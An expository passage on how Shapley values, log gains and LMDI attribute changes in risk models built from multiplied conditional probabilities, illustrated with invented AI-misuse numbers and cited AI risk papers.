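# When Shapley-style attribution misleads in risk models built from multiplied probabilities

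## Risk as a product of conditional probabilities

A quantitative risk model breaks a feared outcome into smaller events, assigns a number to each, and combines the numbers into one estimate, very often by multiplying them. For example, an analyst might multiply the probability that someone attempts an attack by the probability that the attempt succeeds. An attribution gives each multiplied quantity, or *factor*, a share of the risk or of a change in the risk, so that a reader can see which factors matter most. The best-known rule for setting the shares is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

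*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this sort of risk modelling to the nuclear and aerospace industries, and in particular to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale attempt to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure from those of smaller failures. That study used fault trees, which work backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could produce it, and event trees, which work forwards from an initial fault through the success or failure of each safety system. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) calls for the same pairing for AI, with a scenario that lays out the causal steps from hazard to harm, followed by an estimate of its likelihood and severity.

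### Multiplying along a chain

The conditional probability P(B | A) is the probability of B among the cases in which A has happened. By definition it equals P(A and B) divided by P(A), so multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A).$$

To add a third step C, treat "A and B" as a single event and use the same equation again, which gives P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B). Repeating the move for n steps yields the chain rule of probability:

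$$P(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(s_i\mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}).$$

The first step has nothing before it, so its factor is P(s₁). A *chain* is a set of steps that must all happen for the harm to occur, and its probability is exactly this product. The steps don't have to be independent, but each factor has to be the probability of a step *given that the earlier ones succeeded*, not the step's overall success rate.

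Multiplying success rates averaged over all groups can give the wrong risk. Suppose half of all groups trying to make a biological agent are skilled and clear each of two laboratory stages with probability 0.8, while the other half clear each stage with probability 0.2. The average success rate is 0.5 at each stage, and multiplying the averages gives 0.25. The true probability of clearing both stages is 0.34, because four in five of the groups that reach the second stage are skilled, so the success rate among them is 0.68, and 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. Anyone who asks an expert "how often does stage two work?" without adding "for groups that got through stage one" will get the wrong factor and, in this example, underestimate the risk.

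In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) treat dependence between stages differently in their models of biological attacks and cyber-attacks. In the biological model they estimate each stage for a particular type of actor, so the conditional probabilities already account for laboratory skill that helps a team through several stages. The cyber-attack model uses the same formula, which they rightly call the exact chain rule, but they also say that they neglect correlation between stages. They take one set of stage probabilities from a ransomware model and apply it to the takeover of a company's network. The multiplication is valid in both models, so any error comes from the probabilities being multiplied. Touzet and colleagues complain that published work on quantifying AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies.

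### Products in AI risk models

Models of misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, usually multiply probabilities by other quantities. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates yearly harm as the product of the number of actors, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. With invented numbers, 200 groups each making 5 attempts a year, with a success probability of 0.01 and damage of $2 million per success, would cause an expected $20 million of damage a year. The paper separates actors from attempts because AI can both draw in new attackers and speed up existing ones, and a single frequency figure would not distinguish the two effects.

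The success probability is itself a product of conditional probabilities. A step is included only if its failure would stop the attack. Murray and colleagues leave out steps that merely help, and steps whose failure an earlier step already captures, since counting the same failure twice would make the product too low. They also quote a much shorter product from Wisakanto and colleagues: the probability that a dangerous capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it given that it exists, times the probability of harm given misuse.

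Biological threats can be modeled in stages because the work itself is done in stages. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), AI so far matters mainly as help with particular steps of known routes. Anterola and colleagues use a chain of six stages: ideation, acquisition, enhancement, formulation, delivery and evasion. The barriers are mostly informational in ideation but physical in acquisition and delivery. From this, Anterola and colleagues infer that even a large AI gain at the informational stages may add little to the probability of success while the physical stages stay very hard.

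A small chance of delivery limits the absolute probability of the whole chain, since a product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor. It does not limit proportional increases. If AI doubles the chance of getting through ideation, the probability of the whole chain doubles, however small the chance of delivery. What an analyst blames for a rise in risk will therefore depend a good deal on whether they measure it in percentage points or in multiples.

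### Pathways that add

A chain joins its steps with "and". Many harms also have an "or" in them, because an attacker who finds one way blocked can try another. Each such way is a *pathway*, normally a chain in its own right, and the probabilities of pathways add. For two of them,

$$P(A \text{ or } B)=P(A)+P(B)-P(A \text{ and } B).$$

The last term corrects for the overlap, the cases in which both pathways lead to the harm, which would otherwise be counted twice. Anterola and colleagues write the first step of a cyber-attack this way, since an intruder can get in by phishing (tricking someone into giving up access) or by exploiting a software flaw. If phishing works with probability 0.3 and the exploit with probability 0.2, the plain sum is 0.5. If the two are independent, the overlap is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the chance of getting in is 0.44. Unlike the chain rule, this calculation assumes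 independence. An intruder who is good at phishing is probably good at exploits too, in which case the overlap is larger than 0.06 and the total is smaller than 0.44.

A single stage of a chain can have alternative routes. For example, a group could acquire a pathogen by synthesising it, obtaining it from a culture collection or isolating it from the environment. Anterola and colleagues point out that using the probability of just one route for the whole stage understates the risk.

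Expected harms are easier to add than probabilities. The expected losses from two pathways can be summed without correction, even when the pathways depend on each other, as long as each loss is counted under only one of them. That condition may not hold in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, where Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) model expected harm from terrorism as attempt rate times success rate times severity. They warn that several of their pathways share a driver, the spread of AI capabilities, and that they may be counting it more than once.

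Sometimes the pathways exclude each other and no overlap exists. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, treat the argument that AI will bring about human extinction or permanent disempowerment as a sequence of premises. Transformative AI, able to do every economically valuable task better than people, arrives with probability p₁. Given that, it takes over key decisions with probability p₂. Given a takeover, its goals conflict with human flourishing with probability p₃. If instead its goals start out well aligned, it may still be unable to correct them as circumstances change, with probability p₄. Hence

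$$P(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

An AI system cannot be both misaligned and aligned at the outset, so the two terms add. With every premise at 0.5, they are 0.125 and 0.0625, or about 19% in total. Growiec and Prettner get nearly the same total, 20%, from a different set of beliefs, in which transformative AI is certain, takeover and misalignment each have probability 0.3, and failure to self-correct has probability 0.5. They chose these values as illustrations because they know of no survey that has asked experts to estimate the four premises separately. Even so, two people can agree on the size of a risk and disagree about almost everything that produces it. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use, raise the same issue when someone attaches probabilities to their claims.

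In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist that each step from a local failure to an existential outcome needs its own evidence. They refuse to combine factors such as capability, autonomy and access into one universal product, because the relevant conditions differ from mechanism to mechanism. Their objection applies to a single chain of probabilities for all AI risk, but it allows a separate chain for each mechanism if there is evidence for its probabilities.

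### An invented attack and four questions about it

Suppose a would-be attacker may use an AI model over the course of a year, and the attack has three steps. In the *attempt* step, the attacker asks the model for help. In the *assistance* step, the model supplies something useful, given that the attacker asked. In the *success* step, the attack works, given that the attacker asked and got help. This chain leaves out attacks made without the model's help, which would be another pathway. The developer then replaces the model with a more capable one, and the factors change. All the values are made up.

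| Factor | Earlier model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Assistance, given an attempt | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Success, given attempt and assistance | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Risk (product) | 0.01 | 0.12 |

The risk has gone up twelvefold, by 0.11. A manager who asks "which factor is responsible?" could mean at least four things.

The question *What caused the rise?* concerns only what changed between two sets of values. Attempts grew by a factor of 1.2, assistance by 4 and success by 2.5, so the risk grew by a factor of 12. An answer has to divide the increase of 0.11 among three factors that acted together. The earlier values are the *baseline*, or reference point, and a different baseline would mean a different rise to explain.

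Finding where attempts fail requires only one set of values. Out of 1,000 would-be attackers with the new model, 600 make an attempt, 240 of those get useful help, and 120 of those succeed. So 360 attempts fail at the assistance step and 120 at the success step. The other 400 people never try. Whether they count as failed attempts is a matter of definition, which an analyst should settle before drawing any charts.

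If assistance returns to 0.1 and the other two factors keep their new values, the risk drops to 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.03. This predicts the effect of one specific change, which need not match the share of the past rise attributed to assistance.

The table is not enough to decide where to spend money, because it includes no measures for reducing risk and no prices. A filter that lowered the probability of assistance from 0.4 to 0.3 would lower the risk from 0.12 to 0.09. Whether the filter is worth buying depends on its cost and on what else the same budget could pay for.

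It is easy to use the answer to one question as the answer to another. Murray and colleagues expect risk models to guide mitigation by exposing the bottlenecks in a pathway, which means using where attempts fail to decide where to spend. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which presents nine models of cyber-attack, suggests that defenders set priorities by where AI has helped attackers most, which means using an answer about causes to make the same decision. Both may be decent rules of thumb. But the step where most attempts fail may already be as hard as anyone can make it, and defenders may have no way to influence the step where AI has helped most.

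### The Shapley value

Shapley's original problem was how to divide the total that a group of players earns together, when any smaller group (a *coalition*) could earn some other amount. This is difficult because a player's contribution depends on who is already there. For example, an owner has a workshop and a worker has the skill. Neither earns anything alone, but they earn 100 together, so whoever joins second appears to contribute everything.

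The solution is to average over the orders of joining. Let the players arrive one at a time, record how much each adds on arrival, repeat for every possible order, and take each player's mean. The owner adds 0 when first and 100 when second, and so does the worker, so each receives 50. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, describes the value in these terms, as a player's expected contribution when all orders are equally likely. For a set N of n players, with v(S) the amount that coalition S can earn and v(∅) = 0 for the empty coalition, player i's share is

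$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S:\,i\notin S} w_s\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr],\qquad w_s=\frac{s!\,(n-1-s)!}{n!}.$$

The sum covers every coalition S that leaves out i, and s is the number of players in S. The term in square brackets is what i adds to S. The weight wₛ is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three players, it is 1/3 when i arrives first, 1/6 for each of the two cases in which only one other player arrives before i, and 1/3 when i arrives last.

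When applying the formula to the invented attack, we treat the three factors as the players. A factor joins by switching from its baseline value to its new one. The value v(S) is the risk with the factors in S at their new values and the others at baseline, minus the baseline risk of 0.01. The total to divide among the factors is v(N) = 0.11.

Four axioms justify the averaging:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to v(N), with nothing left over.
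- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Linearity: when two games add together, so do each player's shares in them, and scaling a game scales the shares.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms. Shapley used only three because his version of the first also covered null players (Encyclopedia of Mathematics, *Shapley value*).

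The proof of uniqueness starts with a game worth 1 if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T add nothing, so they get nothing. Those inside T are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they get 1/|T| each. Every game is a weighted sum of such all-or-nothing games, so linearity determines the shares in every game. The proof uses each axiom. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) notes that giving up efficiency and symmetry allows a whole family of other weighted averages.

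When Shapley attribution is used to explain a rise in risk, the null-player axiom gives no share to a factor that has not changed. If the attempt probability had stayed at 0.5, its share would be zero, even though half of all would-be attackers would still drop out at that step. A zero share is reasonable when explaining what caused the rise, but it is useless for finding where attempts fail.

The division that satisfies the axioms is also unique only for a given v. Measuring the same change on the logarithm of the risk defines a different game, and exactly one division satisfies the axioms for that game too.

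## Computing an attribution for a single chain

The simplest way to explain the twelvefold rise in the invented attack's risk would be to reset each factor to its earlier value, one at a time, and see how far the risk drops. Resetting the attempt probability to 0.5 takes 0.02 off the new risk. Resetting assistance takes off 0.09, and resetting success takes off 0.072. These drops add up to 0.182, although the risk only rose by 0.11. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) shows the same overshoot for a firm's import bill, which is the quantity bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. There the pieces add up to 130.5, while the bill rises by 86. Part of the rise needs several factors to change together, and this method counts that part more than once.

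### Changing the factors in sequence

Banks forecast the loss on a loan by multiplying the balance owed at default, the probability of default and the fraction of the balance lost, each estimated by a separate model. When the forecast turns out wrong, someone has to work out which model caused the error. The usual method is a *walk*. The analyst starts from the forecast, replaces one component with its actual value, records the change in the loss, and then replaces the next component, keeping the earlier replacements in place. The recorded changes always add up to the gap between the forecast and the actual loss, because each is measured from the previous result.

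The attributions also depend on the order in which the analyst corrects the components. *Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) shows this with a sales forecast. The model predicts a price of $2 and a volume of 16 units, for sales of $32. The actual price is $1 and the actual volume is 10, so sales are $10 and the gap is $22. If the analyst corrects the price first, sales drop from $32 to $16, and correcting the volume then takes them to $10. Price gets $16 of the gap and volume gets $6. If the analyst corrects the volume first, sales drop from $32 to $20 and then to $10, so volume gets $12 and price gets $10. Both attributions sum exactly to the gap, but price has the larger share in the first and volume has the larger share in the second.

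The gap is the sum of the price error at the actual volume (1 × 10), the volume error at the actual price (6 × 1), and an interaction term, which is the product of the two errors (1 × 6). A walk assigns the whole interaction term to a single component, which is the first one corrected if the walk goes down from the forecast, or the last one changed if it goes up from the actual figures.

The factors in the invented attack can be switched to their new values in six orders. Each row below starts from the earlier model's values and switches the factors in the order shown.

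| Order of switching | Attempt | Assistance | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt, assistance, success | 0.002 | 0.036 | 0.072 |
| Attempt, success, assistance | 0.002 | 0.090 | 0.018 |
| Assistance, attempt, success | 0.008 | 0.030 | 0.072 |
| Assistance, success, attempt | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| Success, attempt, assistance | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| Success, assistance, attempt | 0.020 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
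| Average | 0.0095 | 0.0585 | 0.0420 |

The first row follows the order in which the steps happen, so most people would pick it by default. It attributes 65% of the rise to the success step, but in every row where success switches before assistance, assistance gets a much larger share than success. When all the factors have risen, switching them in their natural order favours the late steps, because the earlier factors are already at their higher values when the late ones switch and so magnify the change.

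This also happens with real data. *Structural decomposition techniques* (1998), by Dietzenbacher and Los, computes all 24 equivalent ways of splitting economic change in the Netherlands between 1986 and 1992 among four causes, and the answers vary a great deal. The paper also finds that averaging just two opposite decompositions comes very close to averaging all 24. The same shortcut works for the invented attack, where the first and last rows of the table average to 0.011, 0.0555 and 0.0435, not far from the bottom row.

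### Averaging over every order

The bottom row contains the Shapley values, which Mei and Lin recommend because they average every possible walk. In their sales example, price gets (16 + 10)/2 = 13 and volume gets (6 + 12)/2 = 9. In the invented attack, attempts get 0.0095, assistance 0.0585 and success 0.042, or 9%, 53% and 38% of the rise. These are *raw-scale* Shapley values because they split the change in the risk itself rather than the change in its logarithm.

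No one needs to write out the orders to get them. Let b₁, b₂, b₃ be the baseline values of the three factors and u₁, u₂, u₃ the new ones. Sun and Sundararajan give the share of the first factor as

$$\phi_1=(u_1-b_1)\,\frac{2b_2b_3+b_2u_3+u_2b_3+2u_2u_3}{6}.$$

The fraction is a weighted average of the product of the other two factors, so a factor's share is its own change times that average. For assistance, the change is 0.3 and the average is (0.2 + 0.25 + 0.12 + 0.6)/6 = 0.195, so its share is 0.3 × 0.195 = 0.0585.

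Several fields arrived at this formula separately. According to de Boer (2018), in *Energy and environmental studies*, energy researchers call it the Sun-Shapley decomposition, and it has been part of price index theory since 1920, where it is called the Bennet indicator. Climate modellers had a "linear-sum" method for separating the effects of factors such as ice sheets and carbon dioxide, and *Climate-model factor separation with Shapley values and efficient sampling* (2026) proves that this method also gives the Shapley value.

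With k factors there are 2ᵏ combinations of old and new values, so evaluating every combination for twenty factors takes about a million calculations. In *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026), Mei and Lin treat this as a serious limit for bank forecasting systems, which must be rerun for each combination. A plain product can be handled much faster. Sun and Sundararajan group the combinations by how many of the other factors have switched to their new values and build up the totals one factor at a time, so the work grows only with the square of the number of factors. In *QuadraSHAP*, Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026) turn the sum into a single integral and compute exact values for a product-based model with 396,065 inputs in about five minutes. Computing time is therefore no reason to choose a different attribution scheme for an AI risk model.

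Mei and Lin also warn that every combination of old and new values has to make sense, which is more relevant to risk models. In the invented attack, one combination pairs the new model's readiness to help (0.4) with the old model's usefulness once it helps (0.2), and one can imagine a model with both. If the two figures could not occur together, the average would include a risk that no system could have. Mei and Lin advise merging such inputs into one.

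### Log gains

Now measure the risk by its logarithm. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so if the factors in a set S have switched and the others have not, the logarithm of the risk has gone up by

$$\ln R(S)-\ln R(\varnothing)=\sum_{k\in S}\ln\frac{u_k}{b_k},$$

where R(S) is the risk with the factors in S at their new values. When factor i switches as well, the sum gains one more term, ln(uᵢ/bᵢ). This happens whether i switches first, last or in between. The Shapley value is the average of these contributions over all orders, and the average of a constant is that constant:

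$$g_i=\ln\frac{u_i}{b_i}.$$

This is the factor's *log gain*, which depends only on the factor's own two values. Deriving it doesn't require most of the Shapley machinery. Sun and Sundararajan show that a sum of separate functions of single variables has only one complete attribution that gives nothing to irrelevant variables and is additive across functions. No condition about fairness between players is needed, because the variables have no joint effect to divide.

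In the invented attack, the log gains are 0.182 for attempts, 1.386 for assistance and 0.916 for success. They sum to 2.485, the natural logarithm of 12, so the shares are 7%, 56% and 37%. Using base-2 or base-10 logarithms would rescale all three gains without changing the shares.

Log gains suit readers who think in multiples. If the risk has gone from one in a million to one in a thousand, "a thousandfold" may be more useful than "up by 0.000999". But a log gain such as 1.386 isn't an amount of risk, so multiplying it by the damage from an attack doesn't give an expected loss in dollars.

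### LMDI: log gains converted back into risk

The logarithmic mean Divisia index, or LMDI, is a popular method in energy research that fixes the units. It relies on the *logarithmic mean* of two different positive numbers,

$$L(x,y)=\frac{x-y}{\ln x-\ln y},$$

with L(x, x) = x. Rearranging the definition gives x − y = L(x, y) × ln(x/y), so the logarithmic mean converts a log ratio into a difference. Let x be the new risk and y the baseline risk. The log ratio is the sum of the log gains, and therefore each factor's share of the rise is

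$$\text{LMDI}_i=L(x,y)\,\ln\frac{u_i}{b_i}.$$

de Boer and Rodrigues (2019), in *Decomposition analysis*, trace the formula to work by Montgomery in 1929, long before energy researchers developed it under the present name. In the sales example the conversion rate is 22/ln(3.2) = 18.9, and multiplying by ln 2 and ln 1.6 gives price 13.1 and volume 8.9. For the invented attack it is 0.11/2.485 = 0.0443.

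| Factor | Ratio of new to old | Raw-scale Shapley | Share | Log gain | LMDI | Share (log gain and LMDI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 1.2 | 0.0095 | 9% | 0.182 | 0.0081 | 7% |
| Assistance | 4 | 0.0585 | 53% | 1.386 | 0.0614 | 56% |
| Success | 2.5 | 0.0420 | 38% | 0.916 | 0.0406 | 37% |
| Total | 12 | 0.1100 | 100% | 2.485 | 0.1100 | 100% |

The two sets of shares are close, as they often are in practice. De Boer reports that LMDI nearly reproduced the average over all orders when he applied it to the Dutch data.

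The log-scale and raw-scale shares can differ widely. Suppose one factor rises a hundredfold and another tenfold. The log shares are 67% and 33%, while the raw-scale shares are 55% and 45%. If the first factor rises a millionfold instead, the log shares become 86% and 14%, but the raw-scale shares are still 55% and 45%. Shapley averaging on the raw scale splits the credit almost evenly because at least nine tenths of the rise would be missing if either factor had stayed at its baseline. On the log scale, a millionfold rise counts as six tenfold rises, so the first factor gets six times as much credit as the second. A developer who divided a safety budget in proportion to the shares would spend it quite differently under the two schemes.

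### Why the ranking stays the same

The top-ranked factor is the same under both schemes in all of these cases. Raw-scale Shapley values and log gains always rank the factors of a single product in the same order, provided the factors are positive and both schemes use the same baseline.

Factor i has changed by a ratio of rᵢ = uᵢ/bᵢ. The logarithm is an increasing function, so log gains rank the factors by rᵢ. We still need to show that Shapley values rank them the same way.

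Take any two factors i and j, and let S be any set of the remaining factors. Factor i's Shapley value includes its contribution when it joins S and its contribution when it joins S together with j. Factor j's value includes the mirror images of these, with the same weights. When we subtract one Shapley value from the other, the terms for S alone and for S with both factors cancel. What is left is

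$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr].$$

The weights are all positive. In a product with baseline risk R₀, each bracket is

$$v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})=R_0\,(r_i-r_j)\prod_{k\in S}r_k.$$

R₀ and the ratios are positive, so every bracket has the sign of rᵢ − rⱼ, and so does the sum. The factor with the larger ratio therefore has the larger Shapley value, and factors with equal ratios have equal values.

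For assistance and success in the invented attack, S is either empty or contains only the attempt factor, and each case has weight 1/2. The difference between their attributions is 0.01 × (4 − 2.5) × (1 + 1.2)/2 = 0.0165, which matches 0.0585 − 0.042.

Mohammadi and colleagues' integral leads to the same conclusion by another route. Suppose each of the other factors has independently switched with probability t. The average multiplier from factor k is then 1 − t + trₖ, and averaging over all values of t from 0 to 1 reproduces the Shapley weights exactly:

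$$\phi_i=R_0\,(r_i-1)\int_0^1\prod_{k\ne i}(1-t+t\,r_k)\,dt.$$

Subtracting the same expression for j leaves R₀(rᵢ − rⱼ) times an integral of positive quantities, so the sign again depends only on which ratio is larger.

Changing from the raw scale to the log scale therefore changes the factors' shares but not their ranking. An analyst who only wants to know which factor contributed most to a rise in a single chain can use either scale or just compare the ratios. LMDI gives the same ranking because it multiplies every log gain by the same positive number.

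The result concerns signed values, though, and people often rank factors by absolute size. Suppose the baseline risk is 0.01, the first factor is multiplied by 2.1, the second halves and the third triples. In absolute size, the first factor has a larger log gain than the second (0.74 against −0.69) but a smaller raw-scale Shapley value (0.0156 against −0.0164). A bar chart sorted by length would therefore order these two factors differently on the two scales. This can easily come up in AI risk models, where a new model may be both more capable and better guarded.

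The ranking also depends on how accurate the estimates are. In the invented attack, assistance ranks above success because its ratio is 4 and that of success is 2.5. If the new assistance probability were 0.25 instead of 0.4, the two would tie, and any lower value would reverse their order. Experts guessing at such a probability could easily differ by that much.

### Sun and Sundararajan's uniqueness theorem

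Shapley's theorem concerns players who are either in or out, so it uses only the risk at combinations of old and new values. A factor can also move gradually from one value to the other, and there are many ways to divide up the resulting change in risk. Sun and Sundararajan show that, under reasonable conditions, none of these is fairer than averaging the orders for *multilinear* functions. These are sums of products in which no variable is raised to a power above one, so they include a single chain and a sum of several chains.

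They require the shares to add up to the whole change, and then impose five axioms. Dummy, Additivity and Anonymity do for variables what the null-player, linearity and symmetry axioms do for players. Two more have no counterpart among the Shapley axioms:

- Conditional Nonnegativity: if the function never falls as a variable rises, and that variable has risen, its share is not negative.
- Affine Scale Invariance: measuring a variable in other units, or from another zero point, makes no difference to the shares.

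The average over orders is the only method that satisfies all five axioms for every multilinear function. In the proof, Additivity, Conditional Nonnegativity and a slightly stronger form of Dummy rule out everything except weighted averages of walks, but the weights could still depend on the starting and final values. Affine Scale Invariance removes that dependence, because one can rescale any starting and final values to 0 and 1. Anonymity then makes the weights equal.

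One method, which machine-learning researchers call Integrated Gradients, moves every factor at once along a straight line from its old value to its new one and credits each with the risk it adds along the way. On a multilinear function, it gives the same shares as averaging over the orders in which the factors can be changed. This is surprising because averaging uses only the risk at a few corner points, while Integrated Gradients uses every point along the line. Sun and Sundararajan prove that the two methods agree only on multilinear functions and sums of these with functions of single variables.

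Integrated Gradients still depends on the choice of a path, as Mei and Lin point out in their second paper. Raw-scale Shapley values correspond to a path on which each factor rises by a constant amount per unit of time, and LMDI to one on which each factor grows at its own constant percentage rate. On the LMDI path, each factor contributes to the growth of the risk at every moment in proportion to its log gain, and summing these contributions over time gives the LMDI shares exactly. The developer in the invented example swapped one model for another overnight, so neither path describes what happened. Muller (2006), in *Putting decomposition of energy use and pollution on a firm footing*, proposes judging methods by how well they approximate the true integral in cases where it is known, and LMDI seems to him to perform best on that test. This is a good argument for using LMDI on emissions,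 which change gradually, but a weaker one for using it on a change of model.

Additivity looks like the least convincing of the axioms when the function is a probability, since adding the probabilities of unrelated events produces nothing meaningful. Svitek, Winnewisser and colleagues raise this objection in *Why Shapley Value and Its Generalizations Are Effective in Economics and Finance* and answer that the gains from a higher probability of success can be added even if the probabilities can't. The same answer works for risk, since expected damages can be added.

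Additivity also lets us compute attributions separately for different groups and add them, which avoids a mistake that averages can cause. Sun and Sundararajan describe an advertiser who pays $1 a click for 100 clicks on search ads and 1 cent a click for 100 clicks on ordinary websites. Later both prices double, search clicks stay at 100 and website clicks rise to 10,000, so spending goes from $101 to $400. If we compute the attribution from total clicks and the average price, which has fallen from 50.5 cents to about 4, price gets minus $2,397 and clicks get plus $2,696. If we compute it separately for the two kinds of ad and add the results, price gets plus $150.50 and clicks get plus $148.50. Only the second answer makes sense, because both prices doubled. A risk model could make the same mistake if a new AI system doubled the success rate of both skilled and unskilled attackers but also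 drew in so many unskilled ones that the average success rate fell. An attribution computed from that average would show the change in attackers' success rate as lowering the risk.

For their theorem, Sun and Sundararajan also assume that the function and all the values are known exactly and "are not estimates in any sense", a condition that AI risk models hardly ever meet. Their axioms determine how to divide a change once the numbers are given, but don't help obtain those numbers.

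### What LMDI gives up

If only one method satisfies the five axioms, and it gives 9 where LMDI gives 8.9, LMDI must break at least one of them. Mei and Lin check LMDI against the four Shapley axioms and find that it satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property, but generally not linearity, because the conversion rate L depends nonlinearly on the size of the change. They work around this by applying LMDI to each loan in each month and adding up the results.

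If the shares are computed piece by piece, they do add. The axiom that fails is instead Affine Scale Invariance, because a logarithm depends on where zero is. Suppose each price in the sales example is recorded with an extra dollar included, and that dollar is subtracted per unit at the end. Sales are unchanged and the raw-scale split is still 13 and 9, but the LMDI split moves from 13.1 and 8.9 to 13.0 and 9.0. This failure seems minor for a chain of probabilities, because a probability has a natural zero that no one is likely to move.

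LMDI's failure of monotonicity, which de Boer and Rodrigues also note, is more troubling. A factor's share should not shrink when the factor moves further in the same direction. De Boer and Rodrigues cite an argument that this failure is unlikely to matter in practice, but it could matter in a risk model. Suppose the baseline risk is 0.01, one factor has risen twelvefold, and a new filter has cut another. If the filter cuts its factor to a fifth, LMDI credits it with reducing the risk by 0.0257. If a better filter cuts the factor to a hundredth, the credit falls to 0.0191. With raw-scale Shapley values, the credit rises from 0.052 to 0.064.

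Zeros are the other difficulty, because ln 0 is undefined. Mei and Lin encounter zeros constantly, since a loan either defaults in a given month or does not. They follow standard practice and replace each zero with a tiny number ε. With 40,000 loans over 24 months and balances of up to $100 million, they find that ε = 10⁻¹⁵ keeps the total loss within about a dollar of the true figure. They suggest trying several values of ε to see how much the split changes.

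LMDI's attribution can be very sensitive to ε, the small number that replaces a zero, even when the total risk barely changes. Suppose that the earlier model in the invented attack had refused every request, so that assistance rose from 0 to 0.4. Raw-scale Shapley values need no adjustment and attribute 65% of the rise to assistance, 7% to attempts and 28% to success. LMDI attributes 85% to assistance if ε is 0.001 and 97% if it is 10⁻¹⁵, and the share approaches 100% as ε shrinks. De Boer and Rodrigues call the logarithmic mean robust to zeros, which is true in that the calculation runs and the shares add up, but here the analyst's choice of ε determines how much of the rise is attributed to the other two factors.

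## Choosing the baseline

Changing the baseline can reverse the ranking, whereas moving a single chain from the raw scale to the log scale changes the shares but keeps the ranking. The table below divides the invented attack's risk under the new model, 0.12, using four baselines. It gives log shares except in the all-zero row, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

| Baseline | Values | Question it suits | Attempt | Assistance | Success |
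|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0, 0, 0 | Which steps does the attack need? | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| All ones | 1, 1, 1 | Where do attempts tend to fail? | 24% | 43% | 33% |
| Earlier model | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2 | What caused the rise? | 7% | 56% | 37% |
| Achievable values | 0.06, 0.3, 0.45 | Which factor could fall furthest? | 85% | 11% | 4% |

Nothing in the arithmetic favours one row over another. An analyst who can choose the baseline freely can produce any split at all. To give factor i a share sᵢ of a k-fold rise, set its baseline value to

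$$b_i=\frac{u_i}{k^{s_i}},$$

and its log gain becomes sᵢ ln k. For example, baseline values of 0.468, 0.312 and 0.0685 multiply to 0.01, just as the earlier model's values do, so the risk still rises twelvefold. But the shares are now 10%, 10% and 80%. A reader who knows only that the risk went from 0.01 to 0.12 therefore can't check an attribution. That takes the baseline value of every factor.

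### All zeros

A baseline of zero makes the shares add up to the whole risk rather than to a rise in it, but it also divides the risk equally among the multiplied factors, whatever their values. Suppose the attempt factor is 0.6 and the product of all three factors is 0.12. Switching any one or two factors from zero to their actual values leaves the product at zero, so the whole 0.12 appears when the last factor switches. Each factor comes last in a third of the orders, so each gets 0.04.

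These shares depend on how many steps the analyst divides the chain into, not on the probabilities. A chain with steps at 0.99, 0.5 and 0.001 would also split into thirds. But if we divide assistance into two steps, the model understanding the request and the model agreeing to answer it, each of the four factors gets a quarter. The total share for assistance rises from a third to a half, even though the attack is the same.

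*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes a similar problem with Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer through a neural network. For a product of three inputs, each equal to 1 with a baseline of 0, Deep SHAP's attributions depend on the order of multiplication. If the network multiplies the first two inputs and then multiplies the result by the third, the three inputs get 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If it multiplies the last two first, they get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The function is the same either way, and the ordinary Shapley value gives each input 1/3.

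Log gains are undefined when the baseline probabilities are zero. Replacing each zero with the same tiny number doesn't help, because each of the three factors' log shares approaches a third as that number shrinks.

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives another reason to distrust all-zero baselines. The meaning of zero can be arbitrary, as when a dataset codes gender as 0 or 1, but a probability of zero has a clear meaning: the step is impossible. All-zero baselines are a problem in a chain because one impossible step already rules out the attack.

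### All ones, and surprisal shares

With every baseline value at 1, the starting point is an attack that is certain to succeed. The log gain of factor i is ln(uᵢ/1) = ln uᵢ, which is negative unless the step is certain. These log gains add up to the logarithm of the risk R, so dividing each by the total gives

$$s_i=\frac{\ln u_i}{\ln R}=\frac{-\ln u_i}{\sum_k -\ln u_k}.$$

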